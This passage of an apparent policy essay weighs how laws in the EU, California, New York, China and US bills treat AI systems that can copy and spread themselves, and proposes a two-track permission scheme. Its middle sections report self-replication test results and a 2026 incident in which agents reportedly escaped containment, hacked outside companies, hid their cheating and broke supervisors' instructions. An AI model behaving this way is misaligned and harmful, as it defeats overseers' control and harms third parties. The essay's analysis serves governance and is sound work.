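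Recital 110 includes the risk of models copying themselves or training other models among its examples of systemic risk. It also connects systemic risk to a model's reach, its autonomy and the way its developer releases it, so it mentions all four properties. But recitals explain a law and do not impose duties. In practice, the provider considers a model's ability to spread in its own risk assessment, after the model has qualified on other grounds, usually the computing power used to train it.

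The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, makes the assessment more specific. Companies that sign it agree to assess the risk of losing control of a model and to consider capabilities including self-replication. A small model that was good at spreading would fall below the training threshold, so its developer would not have to make this assessment unless the Commission intervened.

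Models that never reach the market are a larger gap. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes those that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Under this exclusion, a laboratory could run a very capable agent on its own computers for months. The Protocol's consent procedure similarly does not cover organisms developed in the country where they are released.

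### California and New York

*California SB 53* (2025) covers internal use more directly. It applies to "frontier models", which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. It defines "deploy" as making a model "available to a third party for use, modification, copying ...". California therefore treats open-weight release, which falls under "copying", the same as an ordinary online service, which falls under "use".

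By the time it deploys a model, the developer must publish a report on it. The report must state the model's intended uses, but no duty depends on what they are. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, and summarise its assessments in the report. Every three months by default, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The law gives officials no power to approve or refuse a model.

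The California law comes closest to covering autonomous spread where it lists a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as one of the routes to a catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

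The rules on reporting incidents are also narrower than they appear. Loss of control and the unauthorised removal of weights are reportable only if they cause death or bodily injury, and a third category covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. If a frontier model copied its weights to a rented server and ran there for a month before anyone noticed, none of these three categories would cover the incident unless it caused such harm.

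Finally, the developer must also report a model that deceives it in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, provided the deception did not happen in a test designed to bring it out and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that deceived its monitors while copying itself to the rented server might meet these conditions. A model that only used access somebody had carelessly given it probably would not, although its copy would be just as hard to find.

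A developer must report a qualifying incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The definition of "frontier model" may change soon, because California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update it. The department's mandate does not cover the definition of "deploy" or the list of incidents.

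New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, known as the RAISE Act, takes effect on the same day. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to regulating spread. It would have required developers to report the "escape" of model weights if this showed an increased risk of critical harm, even before any harm occurred. It would also have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm.

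Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she objected to broad duties "without adequate specificity" and that the amendments align the law with California's. The amended law still covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The word "operating" could in principle cover a copy running on a New York server even if nobody deployed it there.

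Developers in New York will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after determining that one has occurred. Under the governor's memorandum on the RAISE Act, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a developer reporting an incident with a model that an unaffiliated person has modified may describe the limits of what it knows. This is a sensible concession for open-weight models, whose developers may first hear of an incident from the news. But a report is also less useful once the weights are public, because the developer can neither inspect the modified copy nor switch it off.

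### Rules and bills that require permission

China's strictest AI duty applies when a company offers a service to the public. Under the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, the company must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion. In practice, regulators decide whether the service may launch. The measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use such models without offering them to the public. A popular chatbot can therefore need clearance that an AI agent kept in a laboratory does not, even if the agent could spread to other computers. This makes sense for a government worried mainly about what the public reads.

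In the United States, several bills would require permission on other grounds. One is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reported that the bill would require developers of advanced AI to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing and approval before deployment. The department would also collect data on the likelihood of loss-of-control scenarios. LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a summary of the bill, explains that "deploy" includes open-source release, so publishing the weights of a covered model would need the same clearance as selling access to it.

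The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go further. It would pause development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, and would then require federal approval before such systems were deployed. The bill has not become law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged it unlikely to pass.

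*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would make superintelligence itself illegal. It defines superintelligence partly as a system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that "can easily be modified" to do so. That wording would probably burden open-weight models most, because their users can modify them without asking anyone.

The bill would also ban systems with any of six "precursor" traits, which could lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) reports that the list begins with the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with such a trait, even for internal use.

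Unlike the triggers in the EU and California laws, this one depends on what a system can do. Reason objects that it would outlaw models already in use, and the sponsors' own announcement supports this by stating that today's models can hack into computers and automate research. A ban that covers nearly every leading model would not help anyone distinguish models that might spread from those that would not. A threshold for each trait would help, but somebody would have to design a test that both companies and regulators could trust.

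Another bill, Rep. Brad Sherman's *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, would fund research through a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology into ways of monitoring AI systems for self-replication, self-preservation and similar behaviour, and of preventing it. A government would need methods like these before it could enforce a rule based on an AI system's ability to spread.

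| What triggers the duty | Where | What the developer must do | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many users | EU, if the Commission designates the model partly for its reach | Test the model and reduce systemic risks | Assess |
| Service open to the public that could influence opinion | China | Pass a security assessment and register | Permission in practice |
| Published weights | EU, below the systemic-risk level | Provide less documentation than for a closed model | Inform |
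| Supply to a third party, as a service or as weights | California; New York similar | Publish a report; large developers also assess catastrophic risk | Inform and assess |
| Acting without approval | EU, as one factor in designation | Test the model and reduce systemic risks | Assess |
| Loss of control that injures someone | California; New York similar | Report within 15 days, or 72 hours in New York | Inform |
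| Ability to spread | EU, only for models already in the systemic-risk class | Consider it in the risk assessment | Assess |
| Training above 10^25 operations | EU | Notify the Commission; test the model and reduce systemic risks | Inform and assess |
| High-risk intended purpose | EU, mostly from December 2027 | Assess before sale; a few uses need an outside certificate | Assess |
| Advanced AI | Sanders–Casar bill, not law | Obtain federal approval before deployment | Permission |
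| A precursor trait | Sanders–Casar bill, not law | Not develop, possess or deploy the system | Prohibition |

None of these laws requires prior consent specifically because a system can spread autonomously, and the Sanders–Casar bill would not either. Under the bill, approval would depend on how advanced a system was, and a precursor trait would lead to a ban that no regulator could lift by giving consent.

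Computer-crime law comes closest to requiring consent for the spread of a self-copying system. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to intentionally access another person's computer without authorisation, so someone who sends such a system onto other people's machines needs the owners' permission. But the offence requires intent. If nobody meant the system to leave its test environment, there may be nobody to charge. Maize that falls off a lorry can likewise grow without anyone intending it.

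### What tests show about self-copying

Researchers have mostly tested the separate abilities that an AI model would need to spread autonomously. In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published RepliBench, a set of tests that cover obtaining computing power, getting hold of model weights, setting up a copy elsewhere and keeping it running. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and on nine of 20 in their hardest versions. Models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

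The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put success rates on its self-replication tests at under 5% for models from 2023 and above 60% for two of the newest. The institute had seen no model try to replicate without being told to, and it thought an attempt would be unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report*, by an international panel of experts, concluded that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities needed to escape human control, but not at a level that would let them do so.

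Copying alone is much easier than the whole sequence. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that two open-weight models had made working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. The models had access to their own weights and a computer to run the copy on. A company's closed model would have to get past the security around its weights, and an open-weight model outside human control would still have to find a computer and keep running on it.

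A system that scores 60% on separate tasks may have a higher or lower chance of spreading. If it had to pass four stages and had a 60% chance at each, it would get through all of them about 13% of the time (0.6^4). But it could try more than once, and twenty independent attempts at those odds would give it about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. The true figure would be lower, because an obstacle that stopped one attempt would often stop the rest.

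These results also predate the models of late 2026, which are much more capable, so they are better evidence of how fast the abilities were improving than of how strong they are now.

### What has happened outside tests

The most serious known incident occurred during a safety exercise in July 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, to look for answers to the task they had been given. The agents also tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions.

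*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, adds that the agents got onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Anthropic and Meta also acknowledged cases in which their systems escaped control and hacked other companies. Sanders cited these events to argue for a bill, but the main facts do not depend on that argument.

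In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) give a longer timeline. They date the first escapes within OpenAI to May and describe groups of agents that coordinated to gain resources and internet access. They are prominent campaigners against building superintelligence, and their account is written to alarm. However, they also report that several groups in succession were wiped out and started again, which suggests a limit on what the agents achieved.

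Escaping containment is only part of autonomous spread. A thousand agents can be a thousand sessions of one model, running on the developer's computers and reaching other firms over the internet. None of the reported hacking required a model to copy its weights elsewhere. If the agents depended on OpenAI's computers, the company could have stopped them by shutting down the sessions once it noticed them, but a copy on somebody else's server would have kept running.

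The incident is therefore strong evidence that agents can break out of a test environment and attack outside systems without a person directing each step, but weaker evidence that they could keep running after their developer tried to stop them. It is also relevant to laws whose duties begin when a system is supplied to a third party, because the agents did their damage during OpenAI's own exercise, without being deployed.

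Under California's rules, whether a developer must report such an incident would depend mainly on the deception category. The agents hid what they were doing, but the developer would have to decide whether the exercise was designed to elicit that behaviour and whether it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. If the developer took 14 days to notice the breach and then used all 15 days allowed for reporting, the state would learn of it 29 days after it began.

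## Whether AI rules should have two procedures

Lawmakers could borrow the Protocol's two procedures to require permission before the release of AI systems that can spread on their own, without requiring it for every chatbot.

### The proposal

Under the lighter procedure, a company could offer an AI product to the general public without waiting for approval. It would enter the product in a public register and follow ordinary product rules. It would have to describe the product accurately, report serious incidents, accept liability for harm, and withdraw the product if a regulator ordered it to.

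The stricter procedure would apply to any system that can act without a person approving each step and can spread on its own. The developer would need a regulator's written permission, based on a risk assessment, before releasing it. As under the Protocol's advance informed agreement (AIA) procedure, a regulator's failure to reply would not count as consent. "Release" would include publishing the weights and running the system with a connection to outside computers, even in a company's own tests. A product with both abilities would need permission however many customers it had.

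In practice, the ability to spread would decide which procedure applied, because a system that spreads autonomously is already acting alone. Autonomy is too common to decide this by itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines autonomous planning as developing and carrying out multi-step strategies "with little or no human guidance", which describes many ordinary AI agents.

This trigger depends on what a system can do, whereas Article 7 depends on the organism's intended use. A literal copy of Article 7 would require permission only for systems that somebody intends to spread, and hardly any company intends that.

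Nobody appears to have proposed AI rules modeled on the Protocol's two procedures, so this section compares the two bodies of law directly. Scholars usually look elsewhere for precedents. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) names the organizations that govern civil aviation and assess climate science, among others, and identifies the International Atomic Energy Agency as a frequent model. *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, suggests less familiar models, such as the treaty on trade in endangered species, which has a database of imports and exports. ETC Group's *Black Box Biotech* connects AI with the Convention on Biological Diversity, but it is about using AI to design organisms.

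### What scholars have taken from gene technology

Several scholars have compared AI with gene technology more broadly. Grotto's *Genetically Modified Organisms: A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance*, published by AI Pulse, introduces modified organisms in terms that would also fit AI. Most scientists and policy elites consider the products safe, while some commentators warn that careless or malicious applications could cause planet-wide catastrophes. Both groups could be right, since they are talking about different applications, and this is a reason to be wary of a precautionary rule that treats every product like the most dangerous one.

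In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He thinks genetic engineering may be the best model if AI becomes easy to develop but could do great harm. His main example is scientists' pause in the 1970s on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 and agreed on restrictions under which the work could resume. Vermeer attributes the success of the pause to a fairly small group of researchers who shared a view of the risks, a consensus that AI developers lack.

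Blue and Hogan (2024) are more critical of Asilomar as a model. They argue that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, copied Asilomar's problematic aspects by drawing up AI principles at an invitation-only conference. A public authority running a permission procedure could avoid this by letting outsiders comment before it decides.

Australia's Gene Technology Act 2000 does this and has a split much like the one in the proposal. Yusoff (2025), in *Regulating High-Risk Technologies*, explains that the Act prohibits all work with modified organisms unless it falls into a permitted stream. Basic laboratory methods and other low-risk work go through lighter streams, as long as the organisms stay in a certified facility. Riskier work needs a licence, with separate licences for contained work and for release into the environment. The regulator's assessment for a licence is typically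 40 to 80 pages long and covers risks to people and the environment, but not economic benefits.

In Australia, if someone intentionally releases an organism from one of the lighter streams, the earlier approval lapses and they need a new licence. The Protocol has no equivalent for grain that a buyer decides to plant. An AI law could copy the Australian rule. An agent would stay in a lighter stream while it ran on a closed network and need permission once the company connected it to the internet.

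By contrast, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that general-purpose models make poor targets for regulation because one model can rank job applicants, write children's stories and draft contracts. The risks of these uses have little in common. A rule for the model itself therefore tends to rely on technical features such as computing power, which are easy to measure but often poor guides to harm.

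Their example of a rule that missed its target is the EU's law on modified crops, which covered recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers turned to mutagenesis, in which chemicals or radiation cause random genetic changes, because the law did not cover crops made this way, and they produced crops with commercially useful traits. Wang and colleagues note that such crops may pose comparable or greater risks. Breeders had used mutagenesis for decades before the EU wrote its rules, but the law gave companies a reason to prefer it. An AI developer might similarly respond to a rule about self-copying by designing an agent that starts a different model on a new server instead of copying itself.

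Wang and colleagues would still allow rules aimed at a specific technology if general law is impractical, if the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and if the rules' benefits outweigh their harms. Requiring permission for AI systems that spread fits the first condition well, since suing a developer does not stop copies that the developer can no longer reach. The benefits could also outweigh the harms if few systems needed permission. Whether the risk is plausible is more open to dispute, because the agents that escaped in 2026 did not need to copy themselves.

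### The argument as premises

The case for the two procedures has four premises:

1. A system that spreads beyond recall poses a different hazard from one that many people use.
2. Regulators can recognise such a system before its release.
3. Requiring permission for every AI product would cost more than it prevented.
4. Products under the lighter procedure stay correctable.

### Spreading as a different hazard

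The harm from a widely used service grows roughly in line with its use. If a chatbot gains 10% more users, it will probably give about 10% more bad answers, and if the company switches it off, the bad answers stop.

With a spreading system, the outcome depends instead on *R*, the average number of new copies that each copy makes before someone shuts it down. If *R* is below 1, the copies die out, and one escaped copy leads on average to 1/(1 − *R*) copies in total, counting itself, or 20 if *R* is 0.95. If *R* is above 1, the number can keep growing. At 1.1, the fiftieth generation contains about 117 copies for each original (1.1^50). A small improvement in a system's abilities, or a small lapse in other people's security, could therefore raise *R* above 1 and allow an incident that would have ended by itself to keep growing.

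One objection is that wide use can do irreversible harm too. If a chatbot with 100 million users gave fatal medical advice to one user in a million, 100 people would die, and withdrawing the chatbot would not undo those deaths. A program that spread on its own but only wasted electricity would be much less serious.

The objection is right about severity, since spreading systems are not always more dangerous. The premise supports a narrower claim that regulators can usually limit the harm from a hosted product after they notice a problem, while for a spreading system the decision before release may be the only effective one. Some hosted products, such as medical software, may need advance approval for other reasons.

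### Recognising the systems before release

A regulator does not need to test whether maize seed grows, but an AI system's ability to spread depends partly on its surroundings. Wang and colleagues add that fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and different instructions can make the same model behave very differently, so test results for one version may not apply to the next.

Errors would also be common if few systems could spread. Suppose five of 1,000 new systems can spread, and a test detects 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The test would flag about 54 systems, of which only four could spread, and would miss the fifth that could. The false alarms would be tolerable if a flag led only to a closer examination. The missed system is the bigger problem, because its developer could release it under the lighter procedure.

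Supporters can reply that a regulator need not rely on one test score. A system that can read its own weights, rent a server and create login credentials has most of what it needs to spread, and an inspector can check for all three abilities. Premise 2 is therefore fairly well supported for systems that someone has built or equipped to copy themselves, but much weaker for a general model that might gain the ability later.

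### The cost of permission for every product

Requiring permission for every AI product would be slow, as a rough calculation shows. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, report that the EU's AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, spread over several tasks. Suppose 100 of them only assessed products and each finished four assessments a year. If companies launched 10,000 AI products in a year, assessing them all would take 25 years.

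Powles and Yusoff argue in *Australia has led the way regulating gene technology for over 20 years* that regulators can oversee an entire technology. They point out that the methods of molecular biology are already widespread, yet Australia's regulator still oversees all uses while classifying some work as exempt or low-risk. They also claim that strict regulation of a new technology "doesn't stop innovation" but saves it.

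They offer little evidence for the claim about innovation. Australia's experience does show that a regulator can start from a general prohibition without examining every experiment in depth, but Australia does this by using lighter procedures for some of them. Its example therefore supports putting the burden of proof on developers more than it supports requiring full permission for everything.

Supporters of wider permission could also reply that one approval per model, like one approval per maize variety, would be far cheaper than one per product, since thousands of products can use the same model. But the regulator would learn less about the risks, which depend partly on how each company uses the model.

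Other critics doubt that AI needs its own procedures at all. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that rules written for a new technology entrench established companies and suppress experimentation. This is a serious worry about requiring permission, since a large company can pay for a long application more easily than a start-up can. In *AI Acceleration Vs. Precaution*, a polemical exchange in Noema between the theorist Benjamin Bratton and Francesca Bria, Barcelona's former technology chief, Bratton argues that European precaution has produced only dependence on others. He is criticizing precaution across a whole industry, so his argument counts more against requiring permission for every AI system than against requiring it for a small class of systems.

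### Whether the lighter class stays correctable

A company can change or switch off a service that runs on its own computers. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, EU authorities can require a provider to withdraw an AI system or restrict access to it, and in some circumstances can ask other companies to block access. These powers make it reasonable to let a product launch and correct it later.

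But a regulator with the power to withdraw a product may not know that it should. When OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, the company took nearly two weeks to notice. Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that the EU law relies largely on reports made before a product reaches the market, whereas the risks of agents often emerge in use.

Products can also change after launch. A company might give a chatbot the ability to spread without releasing a new version, for example by adding a web browser in March and permission to rent servers in June. The lighter procedure would need a rule like Australia's, which requires a new application for such a change. It should probably also require companies to show that they can stop every running copy of a product, perhaps with an occasional drill.

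### A hosted chatbot and a program built to copy itself

Under the proposal, a chatbot that runs on its provider's computers and only answers questions would clearly go through the lighter procedure, even with hundreds of millions of users. It would qualify because the provider can correct it, though it could still cause harm.

A program built to copy itself to other people's computers would need permission. It is hard to see how a regulator could grant it, because the owners of those computers would also have to agree, so a permission rule would work almost like a ban on such programs. Similarly, a government that approves a gene-drive mosquito cannot consent for neighboring countries.

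Ordinary software that copies itself across a company's own servers would not need permission, because the company has assigned those computers to it. Researchers who study self-copying programs could work on closed networks under a licence like Australia's for contained work.

### Published weights and viable grain

Published weights resemble viable grain because the recipient can make more of them, and the sender's stated purpose does not bind the next owner. A person who downloads a model, turns it into an agent and gives it a server is rather like a smallholder who sows maize bought for eating. A hosted service is more like flour, because customers can use the model but cannot copy it.

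Model weights are safer than grain in one respect, because they do nothing until someone runs them on suitable hardware. An oilseed rape seed that falls off a lorry can germinate unaided.

In other respects, weights are harder to control than grain. Milling destroys nearly every kernel, but running a model does not use up its weights, and copying them costs almost nothing. If 100,000 people download a model and each has a one-in-a-million chance of turning it into a system that spreads, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 9.5% (1 − 0.999999^100,000), and one success might be enough. Users can also retrain a model, while a smallholder can only plant the maize as it is.

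Under the proposal, a developer would need permission to publish a model's weights if the model could spread using tools that users could easily add. Most small models would not need permission. For those that did, the regulator would have only one chance to decide, because it could not recall the files once they were published.

Even a refusal might achieve little. Vermeer warns policymakers against relying heavily on controls over the distribution of software or model weights. He cites American export controls on encryption, which probably slowed the spread of strong encryption. Motivated users still got hold of it, though, and there is some evidence that American software companies lost sales to foreign rivals. A national permission rule for weights would have the same weakness if developers in other countries published similar models. It could still delay the spread of the strongest models,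 which few organisations can train.

### Consumer agents such as Dots and Muse

OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse are personal agents for the general public. Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) that OpenAI had opened Dots to $20-a-month subscribers, and that the agents can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*.

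The proposal classifies such agents by their ability to spread. The lighter procedure applies if the models behind them stay on the companies' own computers and cannot copy themselves elsewhere. A rule that contrasted "mass-market" with "autonomous" could not classify these agents, because they are mass-market products that act on their own.

Whether that is strict enough depends on what the agents do with their users' accounts. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters. It lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. If 10 million agents each made one purchase a week and one purchase in 10,000 went badly wrong, there would be 1,000 bad purchases a week. Shops could refund most of those, but nobody can take back an email that reveals a secret.

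These are good reasons for rules on spending limits, confirmation and refunds. They are weaker reasons for prior permission, because the company can still stop and correct the agents.

However, a definition limited to exact copies would leave a gap. A consumer agent with a payment card might rent a server and start an openly available model there, with instructions to continue its task. The agent would not have copied itself, but the model would keep running after the company switched the agent off. The trigger should therefore also cover launching other autonomous systems.

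Neither procedure deals well with harm that arises from interactions between agents. Two shopping agents might each pass an assessment and still drive up a price by bidding against each other. An assessment under the Protocol has a similar limit, since it considers one organism at a time. *Agents in a Tangled Bank* compares AI agents to organisms in an ecosystem and argues that rules should cover the whole system as well as individual agents.

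### Other places to draw the line

Lawmakers could base the stricter procedure on something other than the ability to spread. The table shows how each choice would treat the four cases, assuming that the consumer agents run on the provider's computers and cannot spread.

| What decides the procedure | Hosted chatbot | Published weights | Program built to copy itself | Consumer agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
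| Ability to spread | Notice | Permission if the model could spread | Permission | Notice |
| General capability | Permission if highly capable | Permission if highly capable | Possibly notice, if simple | Permission if highly capable |
| Provider's ability to withdraw it | Notice | Permission | Permission | Notice |
| Tools and permissions granted | Notice | Depends on each user | Permission | Permission for risky powers |
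| One strict procedure for all | Permission unless exempt | Permission unless exempt | Permission | Permission unless exempt |
| Ban on the riskiest class | Notice | Ban if the model could spread | Ban | Notice |

Supporters of a capability threshold can point out that a weak model is unlikely to evade people trying to stop it, and that regulators can apply a proxy such as training compute before a model exists. Wang and colleagues accept both points but object that such thresholds cover harmless systems, such as climate models, and miss harmful ones that need little computing power. A capability threshold would also require permission for a strong chatbot that its provider can switch off at any time.

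**Ability to withdraw.** A line based on whether a developer can withdraw a model follows most directly from the concern about recall. A regulator can test this fairly easily by ordering a company to shut down a product and checking whether every copy stops. But nobody can withdraw published weights, so even a small translation model released that way would need permission unless the law exempted low-risk models. Supporters of open release would object strongly. Vermeer cites a 2023 joint statement, published by Mozilla, which argues that openness, transparency and broad access are the way to reduce harm from AI. Outside researchers can find faults in a published model that its developer missed, but they cannot make everyone install the corrected version.

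AI rules could depend on the permissions a system is given. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that a system that can order materials and control biological experiments needs different rules from one that summarises papers, even if the underlying model looks safe. Gardhouse and colleagues likewise think that the risks of agents depend on their tools, permissions and surroundings. This approach suits consumer agents, because a regulator could allow web browsing freely and restrict large payments or server rental. It works poorly for models with published weights, since each user decides what to connect them to. It also assumes that agents stay within their permissions, which OpenAI's agents did not do in July 2026.

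*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) proposes a related limit on how many consecutive steps an agent may take without human involvement. Developers can count steps without predicting their effects. But the number of steps is a rough measure of danger, since an agent might take 1,000 steps to tidy a photo library and only a few to publish a password.

Registration could support a rule about permissions. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses separate registration regimes for frontier models and autonomous agents, perhaps the nearest published idea to a two-part system. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes enforcing registration through an organisation's software, which would reject any agent that could not prove it was registered. A copy would need its own entry before it could act. The organisation would not need the other agent's cooperation.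 However, an unregistered copy could still run on a rented server and attack computers whose owners had not adopted the scheme.

**One procedure for all.** Powles and Yusoff favour broad oversight by an expert regulator, which would leave fewer gaps for developers to exploit. *Law Proofing the Future* also supports general rules, but proposes that courts apply the existing common law instead of a new statute. Courts can adapt to products that no legislature foresaw, and developers do not have to wait for their permission. But courts usually act after harm has happened, which is a serious weakness if a harmful AI system is still spreading.

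AI rules could ban the riskiest class of systems instead of requiring permission for them. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading scientists from China and the West, sets out red lines that no AI system should cross, including one on autonomous replication. It puts the burden on developers to show, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross these lines. A ban is simpler than a permission procedure and harder for companies to get around by lobbying. It makes most sense if no benefit from a self-replicating system could justify the risk, which is plausible for a program that takes over other people's computers.

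Critics can reply that proving a system will never do something is much harder than proving that it can. Regulators who demanded mathematical proof might ban nearly every advanced model, but ordinary tests would let some dangerous systems pass. The red line on replication is also close to a permission rule, because it forbids only copying without explicit human approval. Lawmakers would still have to decide whose approval counts, since a user who clicks "allow" cannot consent for the owners of the computers to which the system might spread.
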